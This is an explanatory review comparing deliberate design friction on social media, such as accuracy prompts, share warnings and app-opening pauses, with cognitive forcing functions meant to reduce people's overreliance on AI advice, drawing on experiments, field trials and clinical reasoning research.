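# Friction on social media and friction in AI-assisted decisions: what carries over

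## What friction is and what it is meant to prevent

In website and app design, friction is a feature deliberately added to make an action take more time, effort or thought, such as an "Are you sure?" box that appears when someone clicks delete. Designers have mostly tried to remove such obstacles because they expect annoyed users to leave. *A Special Interest Group on Designed and Engineered Friction in Interaction* (Gould, Chuang and Iacovides, 2021) explains that opinion began to shift once it became clear that effortless products can take advantage of the way human attention works. Two groups of researchers have tested whether a well-placed obstacle stops people making mistakes. One group studies how false news spreads on social media, and the other studies how people use advice from artificial intelligence (AI).

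Suppose a woman scrolling through her feed sees a false headline that makes her political side look good, and she is about to repost it. She would probably say it was false if a friend asked her, but nobody has asked, and reposting takes one tap. A pause of a few seconds would work if it got her to wonder whether the headline is true, and if the answer then mattered more to her than the pleasure of sharing it.

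Suppose a man wants fewer carbohydrates in his dinner. He photographs the plate, and an AI system suggests replacing one ingredient with another. The system has mistaken cauliflower for rice, but the suggestion looks sensible and he is about to accept it. The same few seconds would have to get him to look at the plate again, compare it with the system's list of ingredients, and trust his own eyes. They would also have to leave him willing to take the system's advice when it is right.

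### The vocabulary

Researchers define friction differently. Garland, Bak-Coleman and colleagues (2026), in *The case against efficiency*, define it as design choices that intentionally slow people down. Collins, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions*, include anything that increases the time, effort or mental load of getting an AI's output, as long as it prompts conscious thought about the task. A line of text, such as the warning under ChatGPT's input box to check its answers, shows the difference between these definitions. It doesn't delay the user, yet *Exploring a Behavioral Model of “Positive Friction” in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) lists it as friction. Jahn, Rendsvig and colleagues (2023), in *Friction Interventions to Curb the Spread of Misinformation on Social Media*, exclude "sludge", meaning excessive obstacles such as bureaucratic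 form-filling, and "dark patterns", which steer or deceive people into choices that may harm them.

A microboundary is a small obstacle that interrupts an automatic action, such as scrolling or opening an app. *Design Frictions for Mindful Interactions* (Cox, Gould and Cecchinato, 2016) broadened the term, which came from an interview study the year before. The paper compares the effect to keeping a credit card in a block of ice. The owner can still use the card, but may decide the purchase is foolish while waiting for the ice to melt. In the paper's real-life example, some office workers installed a separate phone app for work email so that checking a personal message on a Saturday would not pull them into work.

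A cognitive forcing function is a step at the moment of decision that interrupts quick judgment and is meant to make the user reason about the case. A dinner app, for example, might hide its suggestion until the user has picked an ingredient. This requires more of the user than a microboundary, which only creates a pause in which they might think. Collins and colleagues treat "microboundary" and "cognitive forcing" as other names for friction, which is convenient but obscures this useful difference.

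Overreliance means accepting AI output that is wrong, as when the man throws out his cauliflower. Underreliance means rejecting AI output that is right, as the man would if the system correctly picked out the potatoes the next evening and he, now suspicious, overruled it. A study needs to measure both, because an interface so irritating that nobody opened the AI's suggestions would eliminate overreliance but also waste every good suggestion. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) describes overreliance a little more narrowly, as following a wrong suggestion when the person would have chosen better alone. The broader definition also includes people who would have made a mistake anyway, and whom the AI may have left no worse off.

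Sharing discernment is how much more willing people are to share true content than false content. Experimenters typically show people true and false headlines, ask how likely they would be to share each one, and compare the averages. *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach* pools many such experiments, with answers rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and reports a difference of only 0.053 when nobody intervened.

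Discernment can rise because people become less willing to share false headlines or because they become more willing to share true ones, and these changes are not equally welcome. Suppose a group's willingness to share is 0.40 for true headlines and 0.35 for false ones. Discernment doubles from 0.05 to 0.10 if the figure for false headlines drops to 0.30. It also doubles if the figure for true headlines rises to 0.45, but then as much falsehood circulates as before. *How Accurate Are Accuracy-Nudge Interventions?* raises this point about a 2020 study of COVID-19 headlines. The study's preregistered prediction was less sharing of false headlines, but the gain came from more sharing of true ones.

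### From the emergency department to the screen

Forcing functions reached AI research from medicine. According to PSNet's *In Conversation with…Pat Croskerry, MD, PhD* (2010), Croskerry trained as an experimental psychologist before becoming an emergency physician, and was surprised at how little attention his new field paid to errors of thinking. In *Cognitive forcing strategies in clinical decisionmaking* (2003), he argued that these errors underlie most wrong diagnoses in emergency departments, and that doctors can learn to catch them by watching their own reasoning, a skill psychologists call metacognition. A forcing strategy is a habit that stops an error before it does harm. Croskerry described universal, generic and specific strategies, with the specific ones aimed at known pitfalls.

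The diagnostic time-out is one such habit. *Delayed diagnosis of selected thoracic and mediastinal conditions in young adults* gives the case of a patient whose asthma treatment has not helped as much as expected. In a time-out, the doctor asks whether the patient has asthma at all before turning to the natural question of which drug to add. *Managing Interruptions to Improve Diagnostic Decision-Making* recommends another technique for the same moment, which is to imagine a future in which the current diagnosis has turned out to be wrong. Written checklists serve a similar purpose. Ely, Graber and Croskerry, in *Checklists to reduce diagnostic errors* (2011), suggest that a generic checklist could force a doctor to stop and reflect, and a specific one could force them to consider diagnoses that must not be missed.

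Forcing functions vary widely in strength. In *Cognitive debiasing 2*, Croskerry, Singhal and Mamede (2013) describe a range from removing concentrated potassium solutions from hospital wards, so that nobody can give one by mistake, to a gentle nudge. Cognitive forcing functions fall somewhere between, and in their account these depend on the clinician remembering the rule and choosing to apply it. They also mention emergency physicians who avoid reading the nurse's notes until they have examined the patient, so that they form their own impression first. They knew of no published test of this practice.

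Buçinca and colleagues built ideas like these into software. One of their designs withholds the AI's suggestion until the user has made an initial decision. This is the physician's rule about the nurse's notes, except that the user can't choose to skip it. The forcing designs reduced overreliance in their experiment, which has its own section below. Because the software enforces the step, it happens even when overconfident users don't notice their overconfidence. But software can require a click or an answer without being able to control how much thought goes into it.

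### Why a pause should help

Both literatures use the dual-process account of thinking. In this account, System 1 is fast and automatic and uses rules of thumb, while System 2 is slow, deliberate and tiring. People rely on System 1 for most of daily life, and it often works well. *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research* reviews studies in which radiologists detected abnormalities in medical images with about 70% accuracy in a fifth of a second. Problems arise when the quick answer is wrong and nothing prompts a slower check.

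Buçinca and colleagues apply this to AI advice. In their account, weighing every recommendation on its merits takes effort, so people decide whether to follow the AI based on a general impression of how good it is. Explanations were supposed to help users spot bad recommendations, but some studies suggest that users take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence and rely on the AI more.

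For sharing, the corresponding idea is the inattention account, in which people forget or neglect to consider accuracy when they decide what to share. *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy* contrasts this with a rival account, in which people know the story is false and share it anyway, to provoke or to make trouble. A pause that brings accuracy to mind could change what inattentive people share, but people who already know a story is false would learn nothing from it.

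The dual-process account therefore predicts that a pause helps if the person already knows enough to notice the error. The woman in the first scene meets this condition if she would realise the headline is false after a moment's thought. The man meets it because he can recognise cauliflower. If he had asked about the dose of an unfamiliar drug, even an hour's pause would not have helped him notice a mistake in the answer.

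With news headlines, the condition seems to hold fairly often. *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, a meta-analysis with 194,438 participants from 40 countries, found that people asked to judge accuracy rate true news higher than false news by a large margin, 1.12 standard deviations. Fact-checkers had already debunked the false items, and less clear-cut stories may be harder to judge. Evidence also suggests that people don't always use this ability. In a COVID-19 experiment that *Determinants of individuals’ belief in fake news* summarises, participants separated true from false better when they judged accuracy than when they decided what to share. Bago, Rand and Pennycook, in *Fake news, fast and slow* (2020), found that deliberation lowers belief in false headlines without lowering it in true ones, as one would expect if people already had the knowledge to tell them apart.

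The evidence from medicine, where forcing functions began, is much less encouraging. Monteiro and Norman (2013), in *Diagnostic Reasoning*, concluded that slowing doctors down and teaching them about biases had no impact on error rates, while helping them apply relevant knowledge had some. Norman, Monteiro and colleagues (2017) likewise found that teaching people to recognise biases was ineffective and that reorganising their knowledge brought small, consistent benefits. Norman, Pelaccia and Wyer (2024), in *Dual process models of clinical reasoning*, trace errors to both intuitive and analytical reasoning and say that the typical cause is lack of access to the right knowledge. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* cites mixed results: mental health professionals trained in debiasing made fewer diagnostic errors in a randomised trial, but training in forcing strategies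 made no difference in a study of medical students. Still, a doctor who has never learned about the relevant disease will not identify it by reflecting. It is unclear how often users of AI similarly lack the knowledge they need, and much of the argument over whether sharing and AI advice are alike depends on the answer.

### Delay, thought and reminder

Fazio (2020), in *Pausing to consider why a headline is true or false*, asked some participants to explain how they knew a headline was true or false before they said whether they would share it. She acknowledged that this request could work by making people pause, by making them consult what they already know, or by hinting that accuracy matters. She called for studies of whether any one of these is enough without the others. Designs for AI advice combine much the same elements: a delay, a requirement that users do some thinking of their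 own, and a reminder of a goal such as accuracy.

Delay is the simplest form of friction to isolate. In one design by Buçinca and colleagues, the user sees a message saying that the AI is processing the image, and the AI's suggestion appears after 30 seconds. The user isn't required to think during the wait. Cox and colleagues warn that lockouts, periods when the user cannot continue, work only if people use them to plan the next step, and that people switch to other tasks when a lockout lasts too long.

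Jahn and colleagues simulated a social network in which friction blocked some reposts at random, regardless of quality. Fewer posts circulated, but their average quality did not improve. Quality rose only when the simulated users could also learn from the interruption to choose better posts. This result follows from the simulation's assumptions and is not evidence about real people, but it shows why a drop in sharing is a poor measure of success.

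Requiring people to contribute their own thinking may not make them do it. O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, gave doctors and medical students ten written cases, each designed to trigger a particular bias. For each case, half the participants had to complete an on-screen checklist before moving on. It prompted them to ask whether they were sure, look for what was lacking, consider the opposite and think of the worst case. They got 2.8 cases right on average, against 3.1 in the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They did not take reliably longer either (1,472 seconds against 1,359), and O'Sullivan and Schofield wonder whether people just clicked through. The trial had 76 usable participants instead of the planned 168 or so, so it could have missed a modest benefit. Doctors who tried the tool in separate interviews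 liked it.

A reminder does not have to slow down decisions to share. An accuracy prompt, for example, is a message or question that draws a user's attention to whether content is true. In many experiments, participants rate one neutral headline at the start of the session and then decide what to share as quickly as they like.

Most friction designs combine more than one ingredient, sometimes in a single button. Collins and colleagues made users click a second time to see the AI's answer, and text beside the button compared the AI's expected score on the topic with the user's own. If people then ask for fewer answers, the extra click may have put them off, or the scores may have persuaded them that they did not need help.

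| Design | Delay | Required thought about the case | Reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buçinca and colleagues: 30-second wait | Yes | No | No |
| Buçinca and colleagues: own decision first | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fazio: explain how you know | Yes | Yes | Implied |
| *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy*: rate one headline at the start | Not at the moment of sharing | Only about another headline | Yes |
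| Collins and colleagues: second click with scores | One click | No | Of relative skill, not of a goal |

Requiring people to answer before they see the AI's suggestion always adds a delay. Comparing them with people who see the suggestion immediately therefore cannot show whether the thinking or the waiting helped. Separating the two effects requires a time-matched control, a group that waits just as long but has no task to do.

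## Asking people to think before they share news

Fazio (2020) tested whether asking people for an explanation would make them consider whether a headline is true before sharing it. She recruited 501 people in the United States through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. She used 24 political headlines laid out like Facebook posts, each with a photograph and a byline. Twelve were true and came from outlets such as the *New York Times* and NPR, and twelve were false and came from disreputable sites. Half of each set favoured Republicans and half favoured Democrats.

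Participants first saw 12 of the headlines and rated how interested they were in reading the rest of each story, which made those headlines familiar. They then saw all 24 headlines one at a time and rated how likely they would be to share each one online, from 1 (not at all likely) to 6 (extremely likely). The 260 people in the control group just gave their ratings, while the other 241 first had to respond to the request "Please explain how you know that the headline is true or false."

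| Headlines | Control group | Explained first | Change | Effect size (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 2.17 | 2.20 | +0.03 | No reliable difference |
| False | 2.11 | 1.79 | −0.32 | 0.27 |
| False, new to the participant | 2.16 | 1.74 | −0.42 | 0.35 |
| False, seen earlier in the session | 2.07 | 1.85 | −0.22 | 0.18 |

Cohen's d expresses a difference in units of standard deviations, and 0.27 is a small effect by the usual convention. The effect came entirely from false headlines. The control group barely distinguished between true and false headlines, with a gap of 0.06 points, compared with 0.41 among people who had to explain. In the control group, 57% said they were at least likely to share one or more of the false headlines, compared with 39% of those who explained.

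The effect was small partly because the control group's average rating was only just above "a little bit likely", which left little room for ratings to fall. Fazio argues that a small drop could still matter on a social network, where each share affects how many other people see a post. She also cautions that the headlines were not a representative sample, and that results might differ when suspect stories are harder to spot.

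The weaker effect on familiar headlines could be a problem in practice, because a popular false story may reach the same person several times. Earlier research had found that repetition makes a claim seem more true, and Fazio suggests that this made it harder to dissuade people from sharing a headline they had already seen. Her participants had seen the repeated headlines only once before, earlier in the same session, yet the effect was about half as large as it was for new headlines. Repetition did not make people more willing to share in her study, although it had in an earlier experiment with similar materials, where participants saw the repeated headlines five times.

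### Three explanations for one result

The request made people pause and search what they already knew, and it hinted that accuracy matters. Fazio suggests that because people often believe they understand something until they have to explain it, participants who couldn't say how they knew a headline was true may have realised that they didn't know. Fazio also suggests that the hint may have led people to give less weight to entertainment or to showing which side they were on.

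The experiment cannot separate the three, because the treated group got all of them at once and the control group got none. Separating them would have required a time-matched control, a group that read a line about accuracy and answered immediately, and a group that wrote for just as long about something irrelevant, such as the photograph. The results do count against the possibility that the task made people tired of sharing in general, since they were still just as willing to share true headlines.

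Fazio's participants had to write an explanation for every headline, whether or not they then said they would share it, so refusing to share saved them no work. On a real platform, the explanation box would presumably appear only after someone pressed "Share", and they could avoid it by deciding not to share. This would probably reduce sharing further, but it could also put people off sharing true stories.

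People may not act the way they say they would in a survey. Fazio cites a study that used the same headlines and found that the ones survey participants were more willing to share also got more shares on Twitter. This supports using the ratings to compare headlines, but it is weaker evidence that an intervention that lowers the ratings would also lower real sharing. Someone who has just had to justify a headline to a researcher may answer more carefully than they would act.

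### Reminders about accuracy

Accuracy prompts come closer to testing the reminder by itself. Gordon Pennycook and David Rand pooled all 20 experiments on these prompts that their group completed between 2017 and 2020, with 26,863 participants in total. The prompts came before the sharing task and gave no information about any particular headline. On a scale from 0 to 1, they lowered willingness to share false headlines by 0.034 from a baseline of 0.341, or 10%. They had no reliable effect on willingness to share true headlines.

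*Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy* describes the same outcome as a 72% increase in sharing discernment. This sounds far more impressive than a gain of 0.038, but both figures are correct because discernment was very low without a prompt.

Pennycook and Rand included every relevant experiment whatever its result, so no failed studies are missing from the average. But one research group designed all the experiments, and all of them measured people's intentions to share news.

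On the same 0-to-1 scale, willingness to share false headlines in Fazio's experiment fell from about 0.22 to 0.16, a 29% drop. A larger effect would not be surprising, since explaining every headline asks more of people than rating a single one at the start. But the comparison probably overstates her method's advantage. Pennycook and Rand found larger effects among Mechanical Turk workers than in more representative samples, and also for sets of headlines that people distinguished poorly without help. Both conditions applied to Fazio's study.

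The prompts worked best on headlines that already looked wrong. For 15 of the experiments, Pennycook and Rand had separate ratings of how accurate people thought each headline was. The less accurate a headline seemed, the more a prompt reduced sharing of it, with an average correlation of 0.77. This fits the inattention account, and it means that a reminder does little to stop people from sharing false headlines that seem true.

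*Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy* reports that the effect was larger for people who were older, more reflective or more attentive to the survey, though younger and less reflective people also improved. Pennycook and Rand could not tell whether their samples included any "super-spreaders", the few users who share a very large amount of misinformation.

Researchers have disagreed about whether the prompts work on Republicans. Two teams with opposing views settled part of this dispute in an adversarial collaboration, a joint study whose tests both sides agree on in advance. *On the Efficacy of Accuracy Prompts Across Partisan Lines* pooled 21 studies with 27,828 participants and analyzed the data in 70 ways, varying the measure of partisanship, the rules for excluding participants and the type of prompt. Discernment improved among Republicans or conservatives in all 70 analyses.

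The prompts do work on Republicans, but whether they worked less well than on Democrats depended on the version. The difference was significant in half of the versions, including those for the common prompt in which people rate one headline. The teams therefore still have grounds to disagree about how well the prompts work on Republicans.

Gollwitzer, Tump and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a mechanistic understanding of false news sharing*, compared several interventions and found "only subtle benefits" from accuracy prompts, while warning labels and media literacy tips substantially improved the quality of sharing. They also modelled how people reached each decision. Warning labels changed people's initial inclinations, while literacy tips improved how people processed the content and made them more cautious before deciding. Designers hope for roughly the same effects as those of literacy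 tips when they add a pause.

*Combating misinformation*, which tested nine interventions on 33,233 people in the United States, found more favorable results. Many of the interventions improved discernment for both false and misleading headlines.

### Accuracy ads on Facebook and Twitter

Pennycook, Rand and nine co-authors, several of them at Facebook's parent company Meta, tested the reminders on live platforms. *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads* (Lin, Garro and colleagues, 2024) describes the trials, in which the reminders ran as advertisements and the researchers measured what people actually shared.

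The Facebook trial ran in the United States for three weeks in early 2023 and involved 33 million users. Meta's researchers randomly assigned users either to see ordinary ads or to have an average of 3.2 of those ads replaced with accuracy prompts. The prompts took the form of tips for thinking critically before sharing, a nine-second video encouraging people to check for accuracy, a poll, or a message that 88% of Americans think it important that the news they read online is accurate. The researchers counted a post as misinformation if fact-checkers, a panel of users or Facebook's own software had flagged it.

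Few people on Facebook share misinformation in any given week. The researchers deliberately included extra users who had shared it before, but 93.5% of the sample had still shared none in the week before the trial, and the ads had no detectable effect on them. Among the other 6.5%, the chance of sharing any misinformation in the hour after the first prompt was 2.6% lower than in the control group. For every 1,000 of these users who would otherwise have shared some in that hour, about 974 still did. The ads did not reliably reduce the number of other posts people shared.

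Lin and colleagues found no detectable effect on whether people shared misinformation over the full three weeks. They say this is unsurprising because people's attention soon moves elsewhere, and an average of about one ad a week cannot keep bringing it back. They conclude that people need frequent reminders.

An academic team ran the Twitter trials between October 2021 and April 2022 to test more frequent reminders. The trials targeted 75,763 active users who had recently shared links to low-quality news sites, posts about a "deep state", or hashtags linked to an anti-vaccination protest in Canada. The treatment group was due to see about three ads a day for at least eight days, drawn from 50 videos so that people would not learn to ignore them.

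Users assigned to see the ads shared 3.7% less low-quality content than the control group. Only about 60% of them saw any of the ads, and among those who did, the estimated reduction was 6.3%. The effect did not fade over the course of the campaign.

Several details make the Twitter result less certain. A fourth trial, with 81,290 less active users who had not recently shared low-quality links, found no effect. Lin and colleagues had reason to expect this, since people who are not sharing misinformation have nothing to cut back on. But an analysis that pooled all four trials also found no effect, and there was no significant change in the proportion of users' tweets that were low quality. Outside the Canadian trial, the researchers judged a link by its website's reputation, so an accurate story on a poor site counted as low quality.

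The paper is a preprint with a notice that it has not been peer reviewed. The Kellogg School of Management's entry for it lists no journal.

Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, show how easily a trial of this kind can mislead. They used Twitter ads to show people a video about emotional manipulation rather than an accuracy prompt. They found no meaningful change in what people posted, but they estimate that only about 7.5% of the targeted users saw the video. When they examined different lengths of time after the ads began, they got different and sometimes opposite statistically significant results, which they attribute to noise.

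Their warning applies to the Facebook trial, where an effect appeared in the first hour but was undetectable over three weeks. In its favour, that trial was much larger, and it counted the hour from when each user's first prompt appeared or would have appeared.

One would expect a small effect from an advertisement that people can scroll past. The ads were reminders that left the share button unchanged, so their results are not evidence about making sharing slower or harder. Lin and colleagues suggest that pop-ups, which are harder to ignore, might have larger effects.

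### Warnings that interrupt a share

Facebook has used such pop-ups. *Informative Integrity Frictions in Social Networks* (Garcia-Pueyo, Guthrie and colleagues, 2022) describes a warning that appears after someone presses "Share" on certain kinds of post, including news more than 90 days old and articles that fact-checkers have marked as misinformation. The warning contains a short message and two buttons, "Continue" and "Go back". Pressing "Continue" opens the normal sharing window, while pressing "Go back" or clicking outside the box cancels the share.

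The authors, all Facebook employees, tested the version of the warning for links that mentioned COVID-19. It gave basic information about the linked website and directed people to Facebook's own COVID-19 page. One group of users saw the warning whenever they tried to share such a link, and an equally large group never saw it.

People cancelled the share 45.82% of the time. They pressed "Go back" only 4.51% of the time, and otherwise cancelled by clicking outside the box. Some of the people who clicked outside may have decided not to share, while others may have just been closing an unexpected pop-up, and the cancel rate counts both groups together. People also got used to the warning. Among those who saw it at least ten times, the cancel rate fell by 25 percentage points between the first and tenth showing, levelling off at around the fifth.

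The more useful measure is how often people viewed posts that fact-checkers had marked as misinformation. In the group with the warnings, these views fell by 5.25% for all links and by 12.90% for health links. Total views fell much less, by 0.44% for all links and 1.53% for health links. Because the warning appeared on both accurate and inaccurate COVID-19 links, this difference suggests that it did more than reduce sharing in general.

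Garcia-Pueyo and colleagues think the true benefit may be larger, because they compared what the users in each group saw, which leaves out much of the effect on friends and followers who would have seen an abandoned share. But they don't give the number of users in the test or the margin of error for any figure, so readers cannot judge how precise the results are. They also don't report separate cancel rates for true and false links, which would have shown directly whether people used the interruption to tell the two apart.

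This test also cannot show what the interruption itself contributed, because the box told people something about the source. A cleaner test would add only a click. Henry, Zhuravskaya and Guriev (2022), in *Checking and Sharing Alt-Facts*, showed French Facebook users false statements by a far-right populist party during the 2019 European elections, and found that each additional click needed to share them substantially reduced sharing. All of the statements were false, so the result cannot show whether extra clicks would have reduced sharing of true ones as much.

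A later experiment by the same economists and a fourth colleague included true content. *Curtailing False News, Amplifying Truth* (Guriev, Henry and colleagues, 2023) compared several policies on Twitter during the 2022 US midterm elections. According to a column on VoxEU, an economics website, participants saw a set of tweets and decided whether to share one from their own account. Some could share as usual, some had to click once more to confirm, and others received different treatments, including a message that made them think about misinformation. Guriev and colleagues found that this message was more effective than the extra click or any other treatment at reducing sharing of false news while increasing sharing of true content.

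### Friction with and without learning

Each user in the simulation by Jahn and colleagues has a feed of posts from the accounts they follow. An active user either posts something new or reposts something from the feed, with equal probability. Every post has a quality score and an unrelated engagement score, which represents how appealing the post looks. Users normally favour engaging posts when reposting.

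Jahn and colleagues then varied *f*, the chance that friction stops an intended repost, and *ℓ*, the chance that a user who has met friction before has learned from it and so favours high-quality posts from then on. With *ℓ* at zero, average quality stayed flat however high they set *f*. With *f* at 0.1, friction stopped about one action in 20. Average quality then rose to about 0.41 if users learned half the time, and to about 0.47, an improvement of more than a third, if they always learned.

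Adding more friction did not raise quality further. Users who have learned to choose better posts improve the feed only by sharing them, and heavy friction stops those shares too. The simulated network also remained poor at promoting good posts. The correlation between a post's quality and its popularity was close to zero without learning and reached only 0.139 in the best case.

These figures come from a 2023 preprint. The journal *npj Complexity* published an article on the work in 2025, and the University of Copenhagen's *Small digital frictions can slow the spread of misinformation* (2025) reports the same conclusions.

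The researchers chose the values of *ℓ*, and experiments with people give mixed evidence about which values are realistic. The effect of an accuracy prompt lasted through a session of 20 to 30 headlines, which looks like a form of learning, but on Facebook it was undetectable over three weeks. Jahn and colleagues propose a short quiz on the platform's rules about misinformation, which would demand more than a reminder and would appear when someone is about to share or like a post. They hope to test it with a major platform, or on a simulated one if no company agrees. The trial would need to follow people long enough to see whether they still share better posts after the quizzes stop.

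## Interrupting scrolling and app opening

Researchers can judge whether someone was wrong to share a headline by checking whether it is true, but they have no such check for an hour of scrolling. Only the person who spent the hour can say whether it was a waste or a pleasure. Researchers therefore have to decide what counts as an improvement, and they have variously measured time spent, app openings, memory and satisfaction.

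Zheng and Choe (2026), in *To Stop or Not to Stop*, consider phone use problematic when people intend to stop but carry on anyway. Ten minutes of unwanted use at bedtime would then be a problem, even though three hours of videos on a free Sunday might be fine.

From an experiment with about 2,000 American adults, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) estimate that digital addiction causes roughly a third of social media use. An obstacle that removed exactly that third would leave people with the use they want, but screen time would fall by the same amount if the obstacle removed a different third.

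An unnecessary interruption on social media usually does little harm. Someone who backs out of Instagram loses a few minutes of entertainment, can reopen it at any time, and may have wanted to leave all along. But a user who turns away from an AI assistant also loses its correct answers.

### Reacting to every post

In *Design Frictions on Social Media*, Ruiz, Molina León and Heuer (2024) put a microboundary inside the feed. They gave 30 university students, aged 21 to 31, a phone with an invented social media app containing 30 posts on topics such as cooking, art and yoga. Half the students could scroll freely. To see the next post, the other half had to pick one of four reactions, such as "Like" or "Inspiring!", or press "not interested" to skip.

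Ruiz and colleagues took their idea of mindless scrolling from work on normative dissociation, an everyday state of absorption in which people lose track of time and themselves and later remember little. Drivers who get home with no clear memory of the road have experienced it. It can be pleasant, as when someone is lost in a book, but it becomes a problem when people feel they have lost control. Of these features, the researchers measured only the memory loss.

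The students did not know that a memory test was coming. After browsing, they did a distracting task in which they named the ink colour of words that spelled other colours. They then saw 30 posts, 20 from the feed and 10 new ones, and marked each as old or new. The researchers scored them with a standard measure of recognition memory:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here *H* is the share of old posts that a person called old, *F* is the share of new posts they called old, and *z* converts each share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Without the second term, someone who pressed "old" every time would appear to have a perfect memory.

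The average score was 2.89 for students who had to react and 1.20 for those who scrolled freely. Those scores correspond to about 93% and 73% correct for a person equally accurate on old and new posts. The difference is too large to attribute to chance, even in such a small sample.

However, the students who had to react also spent an average of 8.67 minutes on the posts, compared with 3.33 minutes for those who didn't have to. That is about 17 seconds per post instead of 7, and Ruiz and colleagues acknowledge that the extra time might help explain the better memory. A control group that saw each post for 17 seconds would have shown whether choosing a reaction improved memory beyond the effect of the extra time.

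The design would also look like a failure if judged by time spent. Every participant had the same 30 posts to get through, so the experiment cannot show whether people would stop scrolling sooner on a real, endless feed.

Only the 15 students who had to react rated their experience. Ten said that reacting made them pay more attention, but eight found it frustrating and five felt less motivated to continue. Three wanted to see the feature on more platforms. Nobody rated the ordinary feed, so it is unclear how much of the frustration came from having to react rather than from the app or its posts.

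One participant disliked the reactions because he was a "lurker" who preferred to remain unseen. On a real platform, reactions are usually visible to others, so this design would make people react publicly to keep reading. A private question about the post might have the same effect on memory without requiring a public response.

Before the test, 21 of the 30 students said it was important to them to remember what they engage with on social media. But few of those who tried a design that seemed to help them remember wanted to keep it. Ruiz and colleagues suggest asking for a reaction only every five to ten posts, and letting people switch back to infinite scroll when they want to browse on autopilot.

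### A pause before an app opens

The smartphone app one sec intervenes before the feed appears. Its users choose which apps to open less often. When they tap one of these, one sec shows a message and a short animation, by default a six-second breathing exercise, and then lets them continue or cancel. Grüning, Riedel and Lorenz-Spreen (2023) followed 280 users for six weeks in *Directing smartphone use through the self-nudge app one sec*.

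Participants backed out of 36% of their attempts to open a chosen app. They also made 37% fewer attempts after six weeks than in the first week. Grüning and colleagues put the overall reduction in actual openings at 57%. Participants reported spending less time on the apps and feeling more satisfied with how they used them.

The 57% appears to combine the drop in attempts with the attempts that people abandoned. If attempts fell to 63% of their first-week level and people abandoned about a third of those, the remaining openings would equal about 43% of first-week attempts. This calculation assumes that every first-week attempt would have opened the app without one sec, which is reasonable but may count someone twice if they cancelled and immediately tried again.

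The study also compared participants with their own first week rather than with a group that had no such app. People may install a tool like this when their phone use is at its worst, in which case some of the decline would have happened anyway.

To find out which part of the design mattered, Grüning and colleagues ran a preregistered online experiment with 500 people. They measured how often participants watched real viral video clips with different features of one sec in place. The option to cancel reduced viewing the most. The delay also reduced it, but the message asking people to deliberate did not.

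The most effective part of one sec was the cancel button, which isn't friction in the usual sense because it makes leaving easier rather than making continuing harder. Facebook's warning about COVID-19 links also let people back out, which may explain some of the abandoned shares.

The message's failure seems at odds with the sharing experiments, in which a reminder about misinformation did better than an extra click. This may be because thinking about accuracy gives people a way to choose between posts, while a general request to deliberate gives them no new reason to close an app rather than open it.

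Two of the three authors have a stake in the product. Riedel developed one sec, and one sec's research page lists Grüning as its lead scientist. Their involvement makes replication by outsiders more valuable, though it does not invalidate the results.

### Getting used to the wait

Both men also worked on a longer study, *A Longitudinal In-the-Wild Investigation of Design Frictions to Prevent Smartphone Overuse* (Haliburton, Grüning and colleagues, 2024). It covered 1.3 million attempted app openings by 1,039 people who already used one sec, over an average of 13.4 weeks. More than 80% of the attempts were for social media apps.

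Attempts to open apps fell steeply at first and then levelled off. Users cancelled 33% of them overall, but the share they cancelled also fell over time. Haliburton and colleagues see this as a sign of more intentional use, because once people stop opening apps absent-mindedly, they mean to complete most of their remaining attempts. The same pattern would appear if people got used to the wait, as Facebook users seem to have done with repeated warnings.

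Comments from users support both explanations. One installed the app so that "every time I was using these apps was a conscious choice", and later said they usually had an objective when they opened one. Another no longer found the wait annoying after a couple of months, but added that "it doesn't stop me as much as it did at the start". The logs record whether someone continued, but not whether they had meant to open the app. To separate the explanations, researchers could ask long-term users about their intentions at random moments, or switch some of them to an unfamiliar kind of interruption.

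About 27% of users had at least one gap of more than two days in their records, which Haliburton and colleagues treat as a break from one sec. These breaks were most likely to start on a Friday. Attempts to open apps were high when people returned but quickly fell again, so the habit of opening them less often may depend on keeping the interruption in place.

This study had no control group either, and it recruited people through a banner inside one sec. People who had deleted the app because they found the pauses useless or irritating would not have seen the banner. The results therefore come from people who found the app at least tolerable, and it may work less well for everyone else.

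### A randomised trial with Danish teenagers

The Danish Competition and Consumer Authority's *Disrupting Social Media Habits* (2025) reports a stronger test, a trial with 269 iPhone users aged 13 to 17 in late 2024. An adapted version of the one sec app recorded their social media use for two weeks without interrupting them, then interrupted them for four weeks in one of three randomly assigned ways.

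| Group | Before a social media app opened | Daily time | Number of sessions | Average session length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection | Every fifth time: why do you want to open it, and how do you feel? | No reliable change | −11% | No reliable change |
| Planning | Every time: set a time limit | −31% | −38% | +27% |
| Waiting | Every time: pause for six seconds | −36% | −59% | +40% |

The waiting group had 59% fewer sessions, close to the earlier reduction of 57%, but its time on social media fell by only 36%. Counting openings can therefore make a pause look much more effective at saving time than it is.

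*Disrupting Digital Habits Among Danish Adolescence*, a preprint on the same trial, suggests that sessions may have grown longer because teenagers replaced frequent checking with fewer, more deliberate visits. But average session length would also rise if they skipped only their shortest visits and left the others unchanged. Some may also have stayed longer because they would have to wait again to reopen the app.

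Every group in the trial had interruptions at some point. The percentages in the table compare each group with its own first two weeks, so they include any change that would have happened anyway as the novelty of taking part wore off or the school term went on. Comparing against the change in the reflection group partly corrects for this, and the authority's estimates then imply reductions of about 26% for planning and 31% for waiting. These effects are still large, and they lasted all four weeks.

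The reflection questions had little effect, which weakens the case for asking people to react only every five to ten posts. The Danish Competition and Consumer Authority thinks this is because the questions appeared only every fifth time. But questions may also work less well than a wait or a time limit, and the trial cannot separate the effect of their content from the effect of their frequency.

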